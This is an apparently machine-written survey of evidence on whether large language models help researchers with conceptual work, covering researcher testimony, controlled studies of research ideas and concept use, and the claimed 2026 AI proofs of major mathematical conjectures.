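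All of these can be true at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher could ask 100 questions, of which 80 have answers in textbooks and 20 do not. If the LLM correctly answers 98% of the textbook questions and 20% of the others, it is right about 82 times out of 100. But the researcher already knows the textbook answers and needs help only with the other 20, of which the LLM gets four right. A student who needs help with the textbook questions would get about 78 right answers out of 80 and call the same LLM excellent.

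Alignment theorist Abram Demski describes a similar picture in *All of abramdemski's Comments + Replies*. Demski imagines tasks spread over a landscape, with the easier ones in the middle. An AI that extrapolates poorly does very well across a large central area, but its ability drops sharply beyond it. The comments are undated, but the surrounding discussion treats OpenAI's o1 as a recent model, which puts them in late 2024 or early 2025.

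Demski works on tiling agents, the problem of how an agent can trust a modified version of itself. He thought AI could already have helped to formalise ideas and prove conjectures there if it had been less liable to produce fake proofs. He judged the models of the time "worse-than-useless" for this kind of work because they tended to produce good-looking answers over correct ones. His complaint was more about reliability than a lack of ideas, since he expected the models to become useful quickly if that fault went away.

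Cole Wyeth, another theorist in the same discussions, made the stronger claim that LLMs seem literally incapable of one specific type of thinking. But in late 2025 he wrote that he had underestimated how far the new reasoning models could scale. He had still not seen very convincing original insights from LLMs, but if he had to bet, he would bet that they were coming. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out in 2026, he conceded a bet against rapid AI progress and said he now thought very advanced AI would more likely than not arrive very soon.

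### New concepts

The best reports of conceptual help in 2026 come from mathematics. Mo Putera's quick takes on LessWrong include Jared Lichtman's reaction to a solution found by GPT-5.4 Pro. Lichtman is an expert on primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. He called the solution a proof from The Book, Paul Erdős's imaginary volume in which God keeps the most beautiful proofs.

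Mathematicians then developed a general method from GPT-5.4 Pro's output. It uses Markov chains, random walks whose next step depends only on the current position. A walk that always moves from a number to one of its proper divisors can meet a primitive set at most once, so it makes sense that random walks could help in studying such sets. The mathematicians used the method to prove two conjectures from 1966 and to give a short proof of a third. They wrote that researchers seemed to have overlooked the method since Erdős's 1935 paper.

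The method combines Markov chains with number-theoretic weights, both of which are standard tools. The combination was new, and it helped with problems beyond the one in the original prompt, which suggests that the idea is more than a trick for one proof. Another mathematician, discussing a different ChatGPT proof from 2026, found its key idea ingenious and, as far as they could tell, completely original, although one could motivate it in retrospect.

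A comment in Putera's quick takes points out that mathematicians also invent definitions and formalisms, and that this is a very important part of their research. It is harder to train an LLM to do this. An earlier participant in the LessWrong debates argued that a proof checker can score a proof, but no comparable signal shows whether a framework such as category theory is useful. People learned that category theory was useful by working with it for decades.

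Researchers can also supply a concept themselves and use an LLM to help make it precise. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a post of October 2026 reproduced by LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент*, treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game who may fail to coordinate. The author developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance". It modifies the textbook principle that a plan is optimal if no player can gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. The author had already presented a simple model of self-sabotage in an earlier post, so the basic idea came before this mathematics.

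Outside mathematics, the same kind of report is harder to assess. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that o1-pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024, had come up with a novel idea in immunotherapy. Sceptics on LessWrong asked whether such ideas were original or only combined standard procedures, and whether a lack of ideas was holding the field back, since experiments take so long. Others replied that biomedicine may have more easy discoveries left than mathematics because testing an idea costs so much. Unutmaz could well be right, but an expert's surprise at an idea is weaker evidence than a finished experiment. In theoretical physics, where calculations are quicker to check, Matthew Schwartz has supervised an LLM through a whole research calculation.

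### How much the testimony is worth

Researchers can be wrong about the help they received. eggsyntax warns in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* that a growing number of people mistakenly believe they have made an important discovery with an LLM, and that they far outnumber the people who really have. Experts are much less likely to make this mistake, but they can make a milder version of it. If a researcher gives an LLM enough hints about the answer they favour and asks for ten proposals, one will probably sound right because it restates the researcher's own idea.

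Negative reports have the opposite problem, because people who were disappointed tend to stop trying, and their opinions may describe a model that is a year old. Pixton avoids this better than most because he kept using LLMs and revised his assessment, but he wrote before the strongest models and proofs of autumn 2026. Demski's remarks are even older, so they can't count as evidence about current models.

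The people quoted here are also an unrepresentative sample. Agent foundations is an unusually conceptual field with few quick tests of success, so its theorists run into the weakness more often than a chemist fitting a curve. Pixton calls his own experience highly idiosyncratic. People who write publicly about LLMs probably have stronger opinions, for or against, than those who don't.

Detailed incidents in this testimony are worth more than overall estimates. A figure such as "15% faster" is a guess, and METR's trial in early 2025 showed how wrong such guesses can be. Pixton describes particular steps of the four-step proof and what was wrong with them, and he includes his own misjudgement in spending days on the lemmas. We can't judge from one incident how often such things happen, but it shows how a model can help with a problem and also waste a researcher's time.

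### Experiments on research ideas

Controlled studies avoid some of these problems because reviewers can judge ideas without knowing where they came from. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write one new research idea on one of seven topics. An LLM system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 4,000 short ideas per topic and kept the ones it ranked highest. Expert reviewers rated the LLM's ideas as more novel (5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale) but slightly less feasible.

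This result was surprising in 2024, but it is weaker evidence than it looks against the complaint that LLMs are no use for ideas. The researchers had little reason to give away their best idea, and most probably did not. The LLM's ideas also resembled each other, so generating more produced fewer and fewer new ones.

Reviewers can also think an idea is new because they haven't seen its source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the published work behind 50 research proposals written by AI. The experts found that 24% of the proposals either borrowed significantly from an existing paper or paraphrased its method step for step. The proposals did not mention these papers, and plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching the copying because the wording was different.

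An LLM that has absorbed many papers can thus both help and mislead researchers by reproducing published ideas. When Pixton described a space of polynomials, the LLM pointed him to the papers, so he could cite them. If it had presented the construction as its own suggestion, he would have got the same mathematics but a false impression of who discovered it. Researchers can guard against this by searching the literature for any promising idea an LLM gives them, as if somebody had already published it.

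A good proposal may still lead to a poor study. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either the experts or the LLM. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Between proposal and paper, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the LLM's ideas than for the experts' ideas. This erased the LLM's lead and even reversed the order. The LLM had been better at producing ideas that looked good as proposals, which is roughly what Demski complained about in proofs.

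The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The experiments do show that the results depend on when someone judges the idea. A study that judges only proposals favours whoever writes the more attractive proposal.

Human experts are not necessarily good judges at that stage either. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues showed people and LLMs pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had worked better. On ideas in natural language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Ordinary LLMs such as OpenAI's o3 also did no better than chance on the full set of pairs. An LLM the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time on the experts' questions and 77% overall.

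People describe choosing which idea to pursue as needing human judgement more often than any other part of research. In this experiment, an LLM trained on past results did this better than the experts. The task was narrower than a researcher's usual choice, because both ideas had already been published and a benchmark score determined which was better. A researcher wondering what to study about queues doesn't have two finished ideas to compare or a score to judge them by, and nobody has 6,000 solved examples of that decision to train a model on.

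## Can a model explain a concept correctly and still fail to use it?

Yes, LLMs released up to early 2026 have repeatedly done this in tests. The gap between explaining a concept and using it seems to have closed for work that a program can carry out, but the evidence is mixed on whether models can judge if a concept fits a case. Pixton and the other researchers quoted earlier mostly judged explanations by reading them. In the experiments below, models had to use a concept they had just explained, or apply what they learned in training to a new task.

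### A definition, then a use

When a student defines a haiku correctly, a teacher assumes that the student could also recognise one. This assumption usually holds because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. An LLM may make errors that no person would make. If it does, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it can recognise or write a haiku.

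Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this into a test. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to give the illusion of a real village. The test has five steps:

1. Ask the LLM to define a concept, such as strict dominance in game theory (a strategy that pays better than the alternatives whatever the opponent does).
2. Show it examples and ask whether each one fits the concept.
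3. Ask it to produce an example under certain conditions, for instance a table of payoffs in which only one of two players has a strictly dominant strategy.
4. Ask it to change an example so that it starts or stops fitting the concept.
5. Count the errors in steps 2 to 4, but only for concepts that the LLM defined correctly.

The team tested seven LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases.

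| Task | Answers judged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Define the concept | 224 | 5.8% |
| Classify examples | 2,030 | 27.5% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Produce an example | 224 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 791 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23% of the time, compared with 62% for Qwen2-VL.

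The paper reports 0.55 for classification, double the actual error rate, so that guessing scores 1. A LessWrong critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger and harder to read. The critique then mistakenly halves all three columns. The paper doubled only the classification figures, so the error rates for producing and editing were about 40%.

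The critique's other, more serious objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their test to any people, and students also memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. The critic doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time, but nobody can tell from this experiment. Comparisons with people can also go wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that LLMs lag behind people in understanding simple sentences, and argues that the earlier work overestimated the people and underestimated the LLMs.

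Some of the tasks would also be hard for a person. A request for a literary technique also specified a theme, a form and a word to include, such as a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains "gravity". An answer could presumably fail one of these conditions even if it used the technique correctly. Each LLM also got only one attempt per concept to produce an example.

These objections weaken the claim that only machines fail in this way. They matter less to a researcher, who mainly wants to know whether a correct definition from an LLM is good evidence that its next step will be correct, and for these seven LLMs it was not.

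### Has the gap narrowed?

All seven models are now old. The closest thing to an update is a second experiment in the same paper, which tested whether LLMs agree with themselves. Each LLM produced an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether that text fitted the concept. The LLMs contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

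In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran a larger version with 491 concepts from general, medical and financial tests and ten LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, the LLMs scored 0.89 when judging their own examples and 0.67 when judging their own counterexamples. If chance is one half, they contradicted themselves in about 5.5% and 16.5% of cases, or 11% on average.

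This matches the 2025 figure partly by coincidence, since the concepts and most of the LLMs were different, and the ten still included GPT-4o. But GPT-5.2 alone did no better than the group (0.86 and 0.69), so there is little sign here of a large improvement.

An LLM with a wrong idea of a concept can also apply it consistently and pass every check against its own answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the self-consistency scores with a set of medical cases in which physicians had confirmed the errors that LLMs make. The more self-consistent LLMs repeated more of those errors. This is a good reason not to rely on asking the same LLM whether its explanation was correct.

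In another test, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave definitions to slightly newer LLMs in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting a qualifying phrase or replacing key words. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and the false version leaves out the neural network.

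Ejaz and colleagues found that most of the LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. They had expected the LLMs to recognise the correct definitions and miss the false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient. It often pointed out what was wrong with a definition and then accepted it anyway, so here too a model failed to act on what it had stated.

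The test itself could explain part of this. Replacing words sometimes produced clumsy sentences, which are easy to reject without knowing the subject. The standard's own definitions are terse, and a strict human expert might reject some of them too.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which an LLM writes down a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. Those mistakes disappear when a coding agent writes the algorithm as code and runs it. A researcher who wants the average wait in a queue with an unusual rule is therefore better off asking for a simulation, because an LLM that works through the arrivals in text is more likely to lose track of who is waiting.

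Code doesn't help when the hard part is deciding whether a concept applies, for instance whether a hospital delay is a queueing problem or the result of a staffing rule. None of these tests included the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the current size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

### Orbits without gravity

The tests so far begin with a concept that the LLM has read about. Another question is whether a program that learns to predict something well also learns why it happens. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry couldn't handle.

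Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would get from the first kind of knowledge to the second:

1. They simulated ten million artificial solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals.
2. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict the next symbols, much as an LLM learns to predict the next word.
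3. They checked its predictions on solar systems it had never seen. These were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is 1 when predictions match exactly).
4. They trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, using a small number of correct forces as examples.
5. They had a program search for the formula that best described the forces the network then predicted. This method is called symbolic regression.

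The fourth step is the actual test. Anyone can fill the gaps between a few examples in many ways, and a learner that already works with masses and distances should fill them in accordance with Newton's law,

force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

The network did not recover Newton's law. The team repeated the fifth step on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of m₁, which doesn't include distance. As a control, the team gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities instead of the network's own representation. It recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were sufficient to find the law.

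A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests what such networks learn instead. The team trained several networks on records of games, and the networks proposed legal moves almost every time. When the team trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. Predicting the next move doesn't require the whole board, so the initial training hadn't pushed the network to represent all of it.

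These were purpose-built networks with no physics books in their training data. LLMs are trained on many, so the team also ran a small test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the LLMs got 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. The instructions placed the sun at the origin and called the forces only "outcomes". The LLMs had to predict the other 440 forces, and most of their answers were poor.

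The calculation they missed is short. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) with an outcome of 0.00002908, and three steps later at (−26.04, −7.08) with an outcome of 0.00002909. Multiply each outcome by the squared distance from the sun:

728.26 × 0.00002908 = 0.0212

728.21 × 0.00002909 = 0.0212

These two points are too close together to prove anything, but if the product stays the same at all ten points, the outcome follows an inverse-square law. Every other value is then 0.0212 divided by the squared distance, which gives 0.0000323 at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66).

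All three LLMs could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied. But the test was small, and it also required hundreds of calculations. A code interpreter would make those calculations trivial for an LLM, and a newer LLM might well try an inverse-square law first.

### What networks do represent

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replies directly to the orbit result and traces part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random representation, so the network at first treats two neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had only partly learned which positions lie close together, so it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

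They then gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little random noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions it could use. To see what the network represented, they used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches a given quantity. The table shows how closely the probes could recover the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse.

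| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the orbit as Kepler did when given a long history of positions, and the force as Newton did when given only two. The Keplerian version gave better long-range predictions, so training a network only to predict does not favor Newton's.

This shows that the same kind of network can build a usable representation of a domain, and that details of the training determine which representation it builds. It's weaker evidence that networks discover laws by themselves, because Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's laws need only two successive positions and chose the restriction accordingly. Their data were also simpler, with one planet and the same sun every time. A probe finds only what the researcher thinks to look for and, as Vafa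 and colleagues point out, can't show whether the network uses that information when it answers.

LLMs trained on text also have internal structure of this kind. Liu and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a map of the world can emerge from a language model's internal values. The most recent evidence is from November 2026, when *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues) tested open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and inspect, on 1,600 puzzles with coloured grids. In each puzzle the LLM sees three examples of a transformation, such as recolouring every object inside a frame, and must apply the same rule to ten new grids.

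The LLMs' internal representations of puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or removing objects, were similar even when the puzzles had different rules and settings. This is good evidence that the LLMs had formed an abstraction that carries over from one case to another. However, the best LLM, Qwen3.5-27B, got only 63% of the grids right on average, and no LLM got all ten grids right in more than 24% of the puzzles.

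If an LLM either found the rule or missed it, those two percentages would be almost the same. They differ, so in many puzzles it must have solved some grids and failed others. Some of these failures are probably slips, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The LLMs did best on finding the centre (83% for the best one) and worst on counting (33%). These LLMs are small, and the strongest commercial models would probably do better.

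Results from law are more favourable. A rule's text can conflict with its purpose. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park, read literally, keeps out an ambulance. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) reports five experiments with 13 LLMs. The models responded to both text and purpose across different wordings, instructions and answer scales, and mostly didn't need long reasoning to do so.

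LLMs do more than repeat definitions. They have representations that support some correct use of concepts, but they use them unreliably. How unreliably depends on the domain, and success in one, such as applying a legal rule, is weak evidence of success in another, such as recognising an inverse-square law.

### From a description to a diagram

Software engineers test something close to conceptual modelling when they ask an LLM to turn a text into an entity-relationship diagram or a class diagram. Both use boxes for the kinds of thing in a domain and lines for the relationships between them. Numbers on the lines show how many of one thing can be related to another, for example that each job has exactly one type.

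*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes the early tests. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a problem description, with no training examples or human help, and asked for a list of classes, their attributes and their relationships in a fixed text format. In early 2023, Cámara and colleagues tried ChatGPT as an assistant for the same work and also tested whether it could handle constraints, the rules that a class diagram's boxes and lines can't express. Later systems divide the work. *NOMAD* (2025) uses several LLM agents and tests them on a business database and eight human-written modelling exercises.

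Evaluators can score such a diagram against an expert's solution in the same way as a literature search. Recall falls when a class is missing, and precision falls when a relationship is wrong. A small invented example shows what these scores can hide. Suppose the description reads:

"The workshop cuts and welds. Every job has one type, and one operator carries it out. Each operator is certified for one or more types and does only jobs of those types."

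A reasonable diagram has three boxes (operator, job, type) and three lines:

- An operator is certified for one or more types.
- A job has exactly one type.
- Exactly one operator carries out each job.

The diagram looks complete, with a box for every important noun and a line for every verb, but it allows combinations of facts that break the workshop's rule. For example, Ana can be certified for cutting but not welding, job 7 can be a welding job, and Ana can carry out job 7. The diagram leaves out the word "only" in the rule, which connects all three lines and can't be shown by any one of them. It needs a separate written constraint that the operator of a job must be certified for that job's type.

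An expert's solution would have seven elements: three boxes, three lines and the constraint. The diagram has six of them and no incorrect ones, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 86%, which makes the fault look small.

The fault is large if someone builds a simulation from the diagram. Let the workshop have one cutter and one welder who each handle 10 jobs an hour, and let 9 jobs of each type arrive every hour, with random times as in the first section. Under the real rule these are two separate queues, and a job spends one hour in the system on average. Under the diagram, whoever is free takes the next job of either type. For two equal servers who share one line, the standard formula is

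mean time = service time / (1 − load²)

which gives 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.53 hours, or about 32 minutes. The simulation would run without an error and report roughly half the true time.

A current LLM might well include the constraint here, since the text states it. It would be more likely to miss a rule that nobody wrote down because everyone in the workshop takes it for granted. A modeller who visits the workshop might learn such a rule by asking why the welder is idle while jobs are waiting.

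Even when the rules are written down, LLMs don't always follow them. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) reports tests in which an LLM had to produce a formal description that fits a given diagram and its constraints. GPT-5.5 followed the rules in 95.5% of cases on one benchmark and 82.9% on another. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode, which probably made the results worse.

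Small LLMs did much worse, and forcing them to write correct syntax was not enough. Checking the rules while the LLM was writing helped more. With that check, the share of valid answers from Qwen3-0.6B rose from 36.0% to 66.7% on one benchmark. Similarly, in data analysis, software that checked each operation removed many silent errors. Both methods require someone to state the rules first.

### What a fluent explanation is worth

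Models' definitions in the Potemkin study were right about 94% of the time, so a researcher can learn a lot by reading a model's explanation of an established concept and then applying the concept themselves. It is riskier to take a good explanation as a reason to let the model do the next step, such as deciding which cases the concept covers. The study's 32 concepts were also standard ones, so the 94% figure may not hold for explanations of the researcher's own problem, which no textbook describes.

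Asking the LLM a what-if question is a better test than asking for a second explanation. For example, the researcher can ask about the server in the first section that slows down as the line gets longer, write down the LLM's prediction, and then run a simulation. If the prediction is wrong, the earlier explanation deserves less trust, however well it reads.

The researcher should ask for the prediction before showing the LLM the simulation, since afterwards it only has to explain a known result. To check a diagram or a list of assumptions, the researcher can look in the description for words such as "only", "unless" and "at most" and make sure each has a counterpart. They can then invent a case that ought to be impossible, such as Ana welding job 7, and see whether the model allows it.

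## Do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that the conceptual weakness is gone?

In autumn 2026 LLMs proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and at least one of the proofs depends on a construction that specialists had never seen. These results make it unreasonable to claim that LLMs only recite what they have read, as the failures of older models might suggest. But the proofs cover only part of conceptual work, because people had already stated each conjecture, often decades earlier, and could check the answer reliably. A researcher choosing a question or looking for a good description of a phenomenon has neither advantage, and LLMs did badly in the 2026 tests of such work.

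### A new construction

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, which an internal model had produced. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. Each point must get one of several colours, and each line has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. One can easily find out whether any colouring obeys every rule by trying each colour at one point and following the rules from there.

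Khot conjectured that a slightly different question is NP-hard, which in practice means hopeless for large networks. Given that the best colouring obeys either almost all of the rules or only a few of them, the question is which. If Khot is right, it is also NP-hard for many optimisation problems to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does, as Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

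Proofs in this area represent a colour with a redundant code, so that a test can detect errors by checking only a few places. The classic version, the long code, records whether the colour is in each possible set of colours. With 10 colours, that makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers. A noise test randomly changes a set by a few colours and checks that the answer rarely changes. A later version, the short code, keeps only some of the answers.

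The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, has worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he has known her. In text messages he quotes, she wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike both the long code and the short code. Her judgement deserves weight because she knows the earlier codes and had wanted to prove the conjecture herself. In 2025 Pixton complained that LLMs never seemed to have an idea tailored to the problem, and this code is such an idea.

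People seem to have contributed little to these results beyond stating the problems. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). At first, outsiders could confirm this for only a few results, because OpenAI had published just ten of the prompts, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026). Human researchers were making progress too. Three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

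### Who supplied the ideas

A minimum spanning tree is the set of lines that connects all the points of a network with the smallest total weight, where the weight of a line might be the length of cable between two towns. Computer scientists had long known a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the network, apart from a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. A method that uses random choices removes this factor, but for decades nobody could remove it without randomness.

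On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that does. Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it. Their account is credible because they had good reason to claim more credit.

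The work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was divided more evenly. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis about counting the solutions of certain equations.

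The core of Stepanov's argument is easy to follow. Suppose we want to show that an equation has few solutions. We build a polynomial of degree d that is zero at every solution. A polynomial can't have more than d zeros, so there are at most d solutions. If the polynomial is zero m times over at each solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2, then the number of solutions N must satisfy

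N × m ≤ d

With d = 1,000 and m = 10, there are at most 100 solutions. The number m is called the multiplicity. Mathematicians detect it by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so an argument of this kind for the primes needs a substitute for multiplicity.

Alpöge has described how he and Claude found one:

| Contribution | Made by |
|---|---|
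| Seeing the link to Stepanov, partly through an argument among OpenAI's results that amounted to Stepanov's without multiplicity | Alpöge |
| The plan to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and the search for the right full-scale counterpart | Alpöge, working with Claude |
| How many theta lifts to chain together to imitate multiplicity | Claude |
| Much of the technical work on automorphic forms, in an area where Alpöge has little expertise | Claude |

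Automorphic forms are functions with a great deal of symmetry, and a theta lift turns one such function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Each lift serves as one degree of multiplicity. Alpöge expected this proposal to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

Alpöge chose the problem and the direction, but he couldn't have supplied everything else himself. He works for the company that sells Claude, so he has some reason to praise it. However, he had planned since he was a student to take on this problem himself decades later, and he gave Claude much of the credit for solving it.

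### Old ideas in unexpected places

Other proofs apply an existing idea where nobody had thought to use it. The mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite trick, which replaces a manifold (a smooth space of any dimension) with an object from the distant field of ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems. He considers the problems as far apart as problems can be, and called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). In May an OpenAI model had similarly used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to disprove Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points exactly one unit apart, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

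Older models lacked this ability in the orbit experiment, when they failed to notice that an inverse-square law fitted ten forces. Sauer's trick was in print, so the model may well have read about it in training. That doesn't make the achievement much smaller, because no mathematician who knew the trick had applied it to those two problems.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November. The conjecture, from the late 1970s, is that the permanent of a square table of numbers takes far more work to calculate than the determinant, another quantity calculated from the same table. Aaronson's first impression is that the two proofs look similar. Both have a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, which means building something that differs in at least one place from every item on a list. He calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book".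 Neither proof uses the large research programme that had been aimed for years at a closely related question.

Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. A model can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, but most of the other results are general proofs, which need an argument that covers all cases. The models also did more than confirm what experts believed, since the answer to one of the solved problems, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, is the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

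All this is strong evidence against the first complaint in the opening section, that an LLM has no usable model of its subject. In mathematics, the strongest LLMs now have one at least some of the time. The second complaint, that LLMs do little for the researcher's own understanding, is separate, and people are still working to understand most of these proofs.

### The questions came from people

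The Unique Games Conjecture was a conceptual achievement before anyone proved it. Khot had to see that this question about colours, out of countless possible ones, would explain why so many optimisation problems resist better methods. In 2002 nobody could check that it was a good question, and researchers learned this over the following years as they found its consequences. The model that proved the conjecture in 2026 was given a question that researchers already knew was important.

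First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, covers only the last stage of research, in which the question and the framework around it are already in place. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time so that no model could find them. They tested only the last stage because it is the most precisely specified, but they regard finding the question and building the framework as part of mathematical research too.

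*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the first batch was an informal experiment without grades. The second batch, in June, was a formal benchmark with four AI systems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best of them solved six or seven of the ten problems. In October the best system solved nine, and every problem was solved by at least one system, according to First Proof (2026). The tests are now much less useful for measuring what LLMs can't do, but they still measure only the proving stage.

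A November 2026 report in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives an example of a stated problem where the missing part is an idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

Some of these equations have infinitely many solutions in fractions. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate them all. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one with rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Since August 2026, searches with AI have reached 30, 31 and 32, after people and programs examined roughly ten billion billion curves.

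All the new records use a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, a leading figure in the AI search, has since found several other surfaces that also work. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, one of the searchers, thinks that settling this would take "some kind of genuine new idea", and a collaborator, Lewis Combes, sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

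Still, this is fairly weak evidence of a special weakness in AI, because people have looked for the same idea for much longer without finding it. The report also came out the day before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which required many new ideas. The report does show that a record can improve quickly without progress on the question behind it.

### How often the attempts fail

Pixton's point that a few famous successes can hide a low success rate also applies to the results of autumn 2026. In a lecture that year, Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, he also objected that companies often don't disclose the cost, how much mathematicians steered the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. In August, OpenAI's Noam Brown admitted that the company had tried other major problems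 "without success", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

For a few tests we know how many problems the models attempted:

| Test | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 major open problems | 372 at least in part (9%), about 234 of them in full (6%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 open problems | 2 (3%) |
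| FrontierMath Erdős, four other AIs | The same 68 | 0 |
| First Proof, October, GPT-6 Astra | 10 problems with a known proof of at most 12 pages | 7 |
| First Proof, October, ProofCouncil | The same 10 | 9 |

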